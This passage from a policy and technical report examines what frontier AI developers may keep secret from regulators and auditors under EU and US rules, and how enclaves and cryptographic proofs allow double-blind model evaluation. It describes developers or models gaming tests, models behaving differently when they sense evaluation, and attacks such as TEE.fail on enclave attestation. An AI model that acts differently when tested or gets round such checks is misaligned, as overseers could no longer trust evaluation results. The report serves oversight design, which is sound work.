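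In *Monsanto*, the Court also held that the EPA would take the company's property, even without publishing its protected data, if it used the data to assess rivals' applications in ways the earlier law had ruled out. A regulator or evaluator that works with several developers could similarly use one company's methods to judge another's. An access law would be easier to defend if it gave developers advance notice of the uses it allows.

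The state should also be careful about promising secrecy. An unqualified guarantee makes access easier to defend today, but it creates the same expectation that won Monsanto its claim. If the state later finds something that the public urgently needs to know, it may have to compensate the developer for publishing it. Hattingh proposes that AI laws include a public interest exception from the start, so that developers never come to expect absolute secrecy. Some of the developer's objection to publication would then apply to confidential access as well, because the developer could no longer be sure that the regulator would keep the material to itself.

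Inspections, unlike publication, also raise a Fourth Amendment problem, because the amendment restricts searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The Court has exempted only a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, from the usual limits. A statute that let officials demand a developer's records on the spot and penalize it for hesitating could fail for the same reason. A quick hearing before a judge would largely fix this. It would also let the developer argue that a particular secret is irrelevant to the inspection, which trade secret law alone does not entitle it to do.

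## What do current AI rules let developers keep back?

What a developer can keep back depends mostly on who is asking. In the EU, the regulator can demand almost everything, including the weights, and the law protects trade secrets by restricting what the regulator may do with them. American state laws rely on publication, but developers may redact trade secrets first, and no state official has an explicit right to read the redacted text. The US federal government runs only a voluntary testing scheme and has kept its terms secret.

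### What the EU's AI Office can demand

Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act sorts information about general-purpose models by audience. The public gets a summary of the training content. Companies that build products on a model get the information they need to do so. The most sensitive documents go to the authorities, who must keep them confidential.

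The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises these models. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can ask a developer for documents and information. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request or sends an incomplete or misleading answer, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may do so when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating a risk that could affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. A formal request for access must state the purpose, the reasons, the deadline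 and the fines for refusing.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Article 101 caps the fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap would be €600 million.

Thirteen days before the powers took effect, the European Commission defined the access it can request. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Developers may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. On paper, this access is deeper than any that developers have offered evaluators voluntarily. Even the deepest of the three access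 levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed did not include a developer's training code.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's article on access lets a developer refuse a request because the material is a trade secret. The developer can still dispute the scope of a request, because the access must suit the evaluation's objectives. A check on a virology filter, for example, would hardly justify a demand for the whole weight file. The developer could also ask the EU courts to annul the decision, but by then it might already face the deadline for providing access.

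### What the EU must do with the secrets it receives

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who helps apply the Act, including the Commission, national authorities and outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This duty does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing a secret to expose misconduct. Paragraph 5 of Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

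The July regulation adds rules for the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must look at the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This reduces the risk that an evaluator carries one company's methods to another, but it does not stop an expert from joining a rival later. The Commission must also assess the expert's information security before the appointment, and it can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential material. A developer can object in writing that an expert does not meet the Act's criteria, but it cannot veto the appointment.

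These rules protect better against leaks than against theft. The regulation requires experts to have "appropriate" security but sets no minimum, such as one of RAND's security levels. It also does not require the Commission to leave the weights on the developer's servers. The Commission will set the terms in each access decision, so depending on how careful it is, it could use controlled access or take a copy of the weights.

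Developers have a stronger security objection to another provision. The Commission may make a developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes sense because a developer that can watch the tests could adjust the model to pass them. But a developer would also use those logs to notice a thief using an expert's account. The Commission could protect both interests by keeping its own logs and letting an independent security team check them.

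Developers' secrets can also reach a competitor's lawyers. If the Commission plans to fine a company, that company can ask to see the evidence, which may include documents from other developers. Its outside lawyers and technical experts may read the unredacted documents but may not share the contents with the company. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the material. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document altogether.

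### The Code of Practice on evaluators

The AI Act does not oblige developers to hire outside evaluators, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does so for companies that sign it. According to the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is comparable to one already proven safe, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

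The Code's examples of adequate access include activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get information such as the relevant training data and past test results, along with enough time and computing power. In return, they must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

The same index shows how far practice was from this in 2025. The companies reported the deepest technical access they had given any outside evaluator:

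| Developer | Deepest access | Longest access before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A version without refusals, and no filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Black-box access with filters switched off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI | A version without refusals, and no filters | More than five weeks |

None of the three reported giving evaluators activations or gradients, which the Code lists as examples. The figures are the companies' own and predate the embedded arrangements of autumn 2026.

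Developers could still use the Code's two exceptions to keep evaluators out for the sake of secrecy. If a developer sets security terms that few evaluators can meet, it may be able to claim that it looked for evaluators and found none. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the terms were reasonable. The Code also forbids signatories to store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without permission. Zero-data retention, which some evaluators had negotiated, is therefore the default, even though it makes distillation harder to detect.

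Signing the Code is voluntary, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that developers have been reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. That reluctance matters less now that the office can require access under Article 92, whether or not a developer has signed.

### Redactions in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law aimed at the catastrophic risks of frontier AI models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law gives no one the right to test the model. An earlier version would have required annual outside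 audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, but the final law does not require them.

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lets a developer redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without giving away the secret. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but it does not have to show that text to the state.

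The right to redact applies only to documents that a developer publishes. Developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the law gives no trade secret exception for these. But because they are summaries, the developer chooses how much detail to include. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

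An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to show unredacted safety protocols to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to undergo an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, the governor signed an amended version closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither requirement. It copies California's grounds for redaction almost word for word and takes effect in January 2027.

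New York could still close the gap through a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules, and the Act suggests that these could require developers to send it their safety frameworks. The right to redact covers published documents, so the office could argue that a framework sent to it in confidence must be complete. A developer would probably reply that the legislature removed that duty in March.

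### What an auditor will see in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

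The auditor is entitled to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. In return, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer impose security protocols, which can require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or to copy, keep or remove anything. This is a sensible way to protect a secret a few lines long, but it makes a serious audit harder, because an auditor without notes must still produce a signed report that explains its method and any material breaches. The Act does not appoint anyone to decide whether a protocol is too restrictive.

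Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, suggests that developers write these protocols into auditors' contracts well before 2028. It also predicts that few firms will qualify, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience.

The state will see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two agencies from public records requests. The legislature evidently thought the agencies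 might hold such reports, but gave them no way to demand one.

The audit is also narrower than a model evaluation. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and need not test whether the model is dangerous, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

### Who checks a redaction?

In September 2025, when the bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan were still drafts, Hattingh argued that companies could use trade secrecy claims to hide embarrassing information. Usually only a court can settle whether such a claim is valid, so a redaction stands unless someone challenges it, and the bills gave nobody a procedure for doing so.

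The other problem remains even if every claim is honest. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient new safety test, which a rival could reproduce as soon as it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test is any good. In California, no outsider would have to see the full procedure. In Illinois, an auditor could read it if the audit required that, though perhaps without being allowed to take notes. The state would get the redacted version. The EU's AI Office could demand the full procedure and then test the model itself, as long as it kept the method confidential.

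The gap has widened since Hattingh wrote. The drafts outside California would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document, but New York and Illinois both passed their laws without that right. SB 53 gives officials very little means of checking redactions, although *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes its approach as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim.

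Redactions must be "necessary", so a state attorney general could sue a developer over needless ones. The court could then order the developer to produce the full text, which is probably one reason developers have to keep it. But the attorney general would first need some reason to suspect a particular redaction. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. If a secret is worth $100 million, as Amodei said some are, a developer would lose far less by paying the fine than by publishing.

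Employees may be better placed to raise suspicions about false redactions. California forbids contracts that stop staff responsible for managing catastrophic risk from reporting violations to the attorney general. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's Act has none. California's rule covers only the developer's employees, so an embedded evaluator who noticed a false redaction would have to rely on other protections, such as the federal one for people who report suspected crimes in confidence.

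In Illinois, the auditor could also check redactions, because the audit covers the section of the Act that contains the redaction rule. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed claim. If an auditor objected, the developer could try to redact the objection too, though it would have to describe and justify the redaction in the published report.

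Hattingh proposes two changes. The first is the public interest exception, which would cover only information that people need to understand a catastrophic risk. Developers could still redact on other grounds, such as public safety. Under the second, developers would send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the company and considering other ways to disclose the information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow the government to challenge secrecy claims, and let members of the public request a challenge.

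He considers the first change more important, but the second would burden developers much less, since an official could expose a false claim without publishing any real secret. A state unwilling to override genuine trade secrets could still adopt the second change. It would need technical staff, because a lawyer can't easily tell whether a data-filtering method is new.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

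President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the US government access to their most capable models before anyone else. Cooperation is voluntary, so developers can formally withhold whatever they like. RUSI's commentary objects that a classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers, and that the government has not publicly explained what the access involves. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials get an ordinary account, a version that doesn't refuse requests, or something closer to the weights.

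The government has resisted requests for information about its AI testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the government's tests could train its model to pass them. But that does not explain why the public can't know what kinds of access developers provide or on what grounds they may refuse.

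Developers may also find it harder to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic temporarily cut off all customers to comply. The directive was about a disputed security flaw, not a refusal to take part in testing, but it showed developers how much power the government has over a company that displeases it.

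### What the federal proposals would require

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers hand over more than any American rule now in force. They would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, provide a model's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, which is too much to treat as a minor cost, unlike the penalties under the state laws. The bill also raises the strongest security objection, because a department that held copies of several companies' weights would be a very valuable target for a foreign state.

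According to DLA Piper, the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee private auditors that large developers would hire. Licensing could address Hattingh's doubts about auditors if the government tested their competence and could withdraw a licence from one that was too lenient.

Anthropic published its own legislative proposal in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test the most capable models for four risks:

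- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated AI research that speeds up the other three

The government could block a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would have to meet strong security standards for their model weights and undergo regular simulated attacks.

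Amodei's outline covers the developer's security in some detail, but it leaves open how much testers would see and what a company could withhold from them. Those terms would largely decide whether mandatory testing goes deeper than voluntary testing. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and letting the government block risky training runs. Evaluators inside a company would probably miss less, but a statute would still have to state which systems they could enter and who would decide when the company objected.

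The table compares the rules that legislatures and governments have actually adopted, including those that have yet to take effect.

| Regime | Access required | Ground for secrecy | Who reviews the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents on request; access to the model, potentially including source code, weights and employee-level access | None against the AI Office; Article 78 limits who else may see the material | The Commission, subject to the EU courts |
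| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Independent evaluators with adequate access, information and time | Evaluators must follow security and confidentiality rules | The AI Office, when it checks compliance |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports; confidential summaries for the state | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue |
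| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Same as California | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue, and a new office can write rules |
| Illinois audit law, audits from 2028 | Auditor sees unredacted material; the state and public get a redacted report | Same as California, plus security protocols for auditors | The auditor, as part of the audit; the attorney general can sue |
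| US voluntary framework | Early government access to the most capable models, by agreement | Not public | Not public |

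## Can outsiders test a model without seeing its secrets?

Outsiders can already run a fixed list of test questions on a proprietary model without seeing its weights. In a pilot in the summer of 2026, they also kept the questions hidden from the developer. The pilot used a small model that fits on one processor and did not include the open-ended study of a model's internals that some evaluators want most.

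Developers can limit what a tester sees in four ways, and the stronger protections are harder to use. The four, from weakest to strongest, are a remote interface that the developer runs, a supervised room on its premises, a secure enclave, and a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular answer.

### Evaluators have secrets too

An evaluator's questions lose much of their value once a developer has seen them. If they get into the training data, even by accident, they may inflate the next model's score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study as strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models the study covered. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a test of cyberattack skills may contain material that a government wants to keep secret.

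Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing is unreliable unless it protects both sides. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and *R*ₑ what the evaluator needs from the owner. *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ are the same things with the roles swapped. A mutual privacy problem exists when

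*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need activations, for example, while the developer needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The easiest way to find out is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars contained software that recognised the official test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

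Letting developers watch an evaluation may make it more effective. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could achieve much of this by giving evaluators more information, though evaluators would sometimes waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew. An evaluator could also discuss its general approach and hide only the questions, which would keep most of the benefits of both secrecy and the developer's help.

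### Remote interfaces

Most outside testing goes through an interface on the developer's servers, and the developer decides which operations to allow. It could go as far as allowing the "de facto white-box" access that Tlaie and Farrell describe, in which an evaluator computes on the weights without copying them. Apollo Research wants interfaces that let evaluators turn down a model's internal signals that it is being tested. Anthropic turned down these signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

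The interface protects the developer far better than the evaluator, because the developer can read the evaluator's questions. A developer can promise not to keep them, but Bucknall and colleagues doubted that outsiders could verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Developers can also limit the results that outside researchers see. According to Anthropic (2026), in spring 2026 it let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study how people use Claude without reading any conversations. The teams analysed about 250,000 conversations through a tool called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted. Claude answers it for each conversation, and the tool groups the answers into categories. The researcher sees only the categories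 and the percentage of conversations in each.

The groups chose their own questions, and Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, Anthropic's confidential information, and material that might help people misuse Claude. The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves.

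A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can catch the error by reading them. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks to deal with this. Outside researchers couldn't, because each new dataset needed a privacy review, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. WildChat contains more casual use, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic also changed or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. The affected categories made up less than 5% of each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which ones it had altered and why.

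This method suits research on users better than safety testing, because Claude classifies the conversations. A researcher studying how often Claude misleads people would have to rely on Claude's assessment of its own conversations. A developer could still adapt the design to internal records, such as logs of what its agents did, if it used a different model to classify them and let evaluators read a sample.

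### Supervised rooms

Outsiders have to read some material for themselves. A developer can let them read it on its own computers and premises without taking copies away, much as lawyers inspect source code in lawsuits.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that three researchers investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face incident spent six days on the company's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. On-site access worked well enough, but they did not examine how the behaviour had arisen during training because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded it.

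Apollo Research has proposed a similar arrangement for outsiders who examine a model partway through training. These evaluators would need large numbers of raw reasoning traces, so according to MINT Research, Apollo would have them work on machines the developer controls and limit how fast data could leave. That would stop them from taking away a dataset for distilling the model, but not from remembering a training method. The developer could also see whatever they typed into the machines.

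### How a secure enclave works

The operator of an ordinary computer can read its memory. A secure enclave encrypts its memory with a key that the processor creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops, so the operator sees only scrambled data.

People sending data to the enclave also need to know which software will handle it. They can find out through remote attestation, a report signed by the chip. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that its manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so users can check the signature. Each user also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

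A hash alone shows only that the enclave is running some particular program. Users can identify the program if they can build the same software from public code and get an identical hash. Trask and colleagues call for such reproducible builds for every layer above the chip's firmware, which AMD and Intel keep closed.

They describe a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets as follows:

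1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code. Each can give the other a mock version, so that their programs will fit together.
2. One of them starts the enclave, and gains no special power over it except the ability to switch it off.
3. Both request the signed report and compare its hashes with the software they expect.
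4. Each uploads its code and its secret material through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. Each reviews the other's code and approves it or refuses.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should get it. It then shuts down.

The code review is difficult because the code can be secret too. The designers solve this by breaking the code into operations so basic that they reveal nothing secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. A developer can black out part of its code if the software confirms that the hidden part uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading the hidden part. This makes the questions much harder to steal, if the list is right and the software that enforces it has no flaws.

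Each side still has to trust the chip maker, and trust that it won't collude with the cloud company. Errors in the surrounding software can also undo the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in WhatsApp's enclave system, eight of them serious. The system loaded some configuration files after computing the hashes, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added harmful code without changing the attestation. The audit led to fixes, but it shows why someone independent should inspect the software around a test before either side relies on it.

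### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage leads, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model from 2025. The test used unreleased questions that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

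Both tests ran in an enclave on Google Cloud, using PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that handles the uploads and approvals. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI decrypted and graded its own results. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

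AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free usage credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

Trask and colleagues admit that the pilot fell short of their design in three ways:

- Google could not easily rewrite the model's code using only open-source operations, so the evaluators could not check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical hash, because each build includes private signing keys.
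- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

These gaps matter because Google was also the developer and the cloud operator. An enclave is supposed to prevent cheating unless its operator colludes with a separate chip maker, but AVERI had to trust Google at several points. That reliance is tolerable for a trial with a small model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be most valuable for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators, who would have good reason to want a host other than the company under test.

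The published accounts describe only question-and-answer testing. The evaluators did not examine activations, fine-tune the model or give it long tasks with tools, so the pilot's protections applied to a black-box test.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat its enclaves. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through (*TEE.fail*, 2026). It cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

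The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same scrambled text. When the processor signs something, it first fills a table with values that an attacker can calculate. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each value, then watched which one the processor fetched at each step. The sequence revealed the secret signing key.

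With an Intel key obtained in this way, the researchers could sign attestation reports for software that no enclave was protecting. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a report from a different computer. According to SecurityWeek, two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newer type, which the latest Intel and AMD enclaves use. Both companies consider physical attacks outside what enclaves are meant to stop, and Intel told the researchers that it could not fix current processors with an update.

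The pilot relied on Intel's and NVIDIA's protections, and TEE.fail defeated both. The consequences of the attack depend on whose building the enclave is in. If it is in the developer's data centre, the developer could in principle use the attack to read the evaluator's questions, but the weights are no more exposed than before. If it is in the evaluator's building, a forged report could persuade the developer to send its weights to an unprotected machine. TEE.fail therefore gives a developer a strong reason to refuse to send weights to an evaluator's enclave, but little reason to refuse a test in its own.

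A cloud company with no stake in the result could host the test instead. Chuang and colleagues report that some enclave users now check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only specific processors they know are in safe places.

### Speed, size and the model customers use

A developer could use an enclave test to show that one version of a model is safe, then sell another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a prototype meant to prevent this. After a test, the enclave publishes a signed record linking the score to hashes of the weights and the test. When a customer uses the model, another enclave checks the weights against that record and stops if they differ. Without seeing the weights, the customer gets evidence that the answer came from the tested model, but the developer has to run its commercial service in enclaves.

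Their prototype was slow. It ran a model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave. At those speeds, an evaluation that needs 100 million tokens would take one machine about 630 days instead of six. The enclave caused little of the delay, since the same processors produced only 2.04 tokens per second without it. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original. The prototype can prove that a compressed model came from the original, but it can't prove that the two behave alike.

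Graphics processors with built-in enclaves are much faster. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%, though they took this figure from NVIDIA's measurements and did not time their own test. Model size is a harder problem. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 processors like the pilot's, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to store its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to connect that many enclaves next, but the timing of messages between processors may reveal something about the model.

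Approval takes more time than computation when the test is small. OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, using an old public model and five rows of public data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the session took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in the 2026 pilot, according to its report.

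### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights, such as their hash. Someone sends a question, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

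Producing a cryptographic proof of a model's answer takes much longer than producing the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models. The proof took 388 seconds to make and about two seconds to check. If one such proof could cover a whole transcript, making proofs for 20,000 transcripts would take about 90 days on one machine.

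*zkComposer* (2026) found that proofs stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads because the threads were waiting for data from memory. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. But *Beyond Training* (September 2026) estimated that proofs for frontier models still cost orders of magnitude too much to be commercially viable, and none of the four vendors it examined sold the technology.

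Methods that need less computation reveal some secret information. The lightweight alternative in *Towards Verifiable AI* generates its proofs in milliseconds, but each proof contains a sample of the model's activations and weights, which a developer wants to hide.

Even a perfect proof of the kind described in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) would hide the weights and activations from auditors but would not hide the auditors' questions from the developer. It also wouldn't show how much computation the model needed, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* explains, so a developer could commit to weights that leave most of the declared model doing almost nothing. An evaluator would also need proof that customers' answers come from the same committed weights as the test answers.

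Commitments can also stop a developer from cheating by adjusting its model to suit the test. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor states what it will measure, the developer commits to a finished model, and the auditor then chooses the test material. The proofs took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, though they covered only some of its operations. The test material becomes a public part of the proof, so the auditor needs new material each time. An auditor could follow the same sequence without the computationally demanding proofs by having the developer publish a hash of the weights and then running the test in an enclave.

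### Results that leak, and tests nobody can plan

An enclave releases whatever the two sides agreed to, which can be too much. AVERI received Gemini's full answers, which a dishonest evaluator could use for distillation. An enclave could instead grade the answers internally and release only a score. This would largely block distillation and stop an evaluator from collecting the logits that reveal a model's hidden size. But no person would then read the answers, so a grading fault could go unnoticed, as it can with Anthropic Insights.

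Totals can also reveal information about individual conversations. Suppose a tool reports that 40 of 1,000 conversations concern a medical problem, and then reports 39 after someone removes one conversation. The two totals reveal that the removed conversation concerned a medical problem. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how many overlapping questions a researcher may ask.

Test results can also reveal the evaluator's secrets. A developer needs to know where its model failed to fix it, but a detailed account of the failures shows what the test covered. MLCommons keeps questions in reserve to replace any that are exposed.

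Investigating a model's internals is the hardest work to fit into an enclave. An evaluator looking for hidden deception might examine some activations, notice something odd, edit the model's reasoning to see what changes, and then design another experiment. Both sides would have to approve each new piece of code. At 28 minutes an approval, 40 experiments would take nearly 19 hours of meetings. The two sides could approve a list of operations in advance, such as training a detector on activations and releasing only its accuracy. That would cover much routine white-box work, but not experiments nobody had anticipated. Apollo Research expects sensitive work to take place in isolated environments and leaves the technical details to future research.

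### Which objections the tools answer

| Tool | Leaks of methods to rivals | Distillation | Theft of weights | Are the evaluator's questions hidden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote interface | Answers it if the developer supplies few details of its methods | Leaves it, though the developer can log and limit queries | Largely answers it if the account can't reach the stored weights | No |
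| Supervised room | Stops copying, but not memory | Largely answers it, because transcripts stay inside | Largely answers it if the room's computers can't reach the stored weights | Only if the developer agrees not to watch |
| Secure enclave | Largely answers it by hiding code and architecture | Answers it only if the text stays inside | Answers it if the developer hosts the enclave; otherwise depends on the building's security | Yes, if the host and the chip are trustworthy |
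| Zero-knowledge proof | Hides weights but usually reveals the architecture | Leaves it, because the answers come out | Answers it | No |

The weight-theft objection is the easiest to answer, because all four tools can keep the weight file from testers. The distillation objection is harder to answer, because evaluators usually need to read the model's outputs.

None of these tools helps much when an evaluator has to understand the developer's methods. Someone judging whether a company filtered its training data properly or responded sensibly to warning signs during training has to read about what the company did. An evaluator could use an enclave to count how many virology papers got past a filter, but would still have to judge whether the filter was a good one.

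Model size also limits what a law could require today. A developer could reasonably say that it can't yet run its largest model in an enclave, but an evaluator could still test the model on the developer's servers through an ordinary interface. The evaluator would then have only the developer's contractual promise that nobody will keep or study the test questions.

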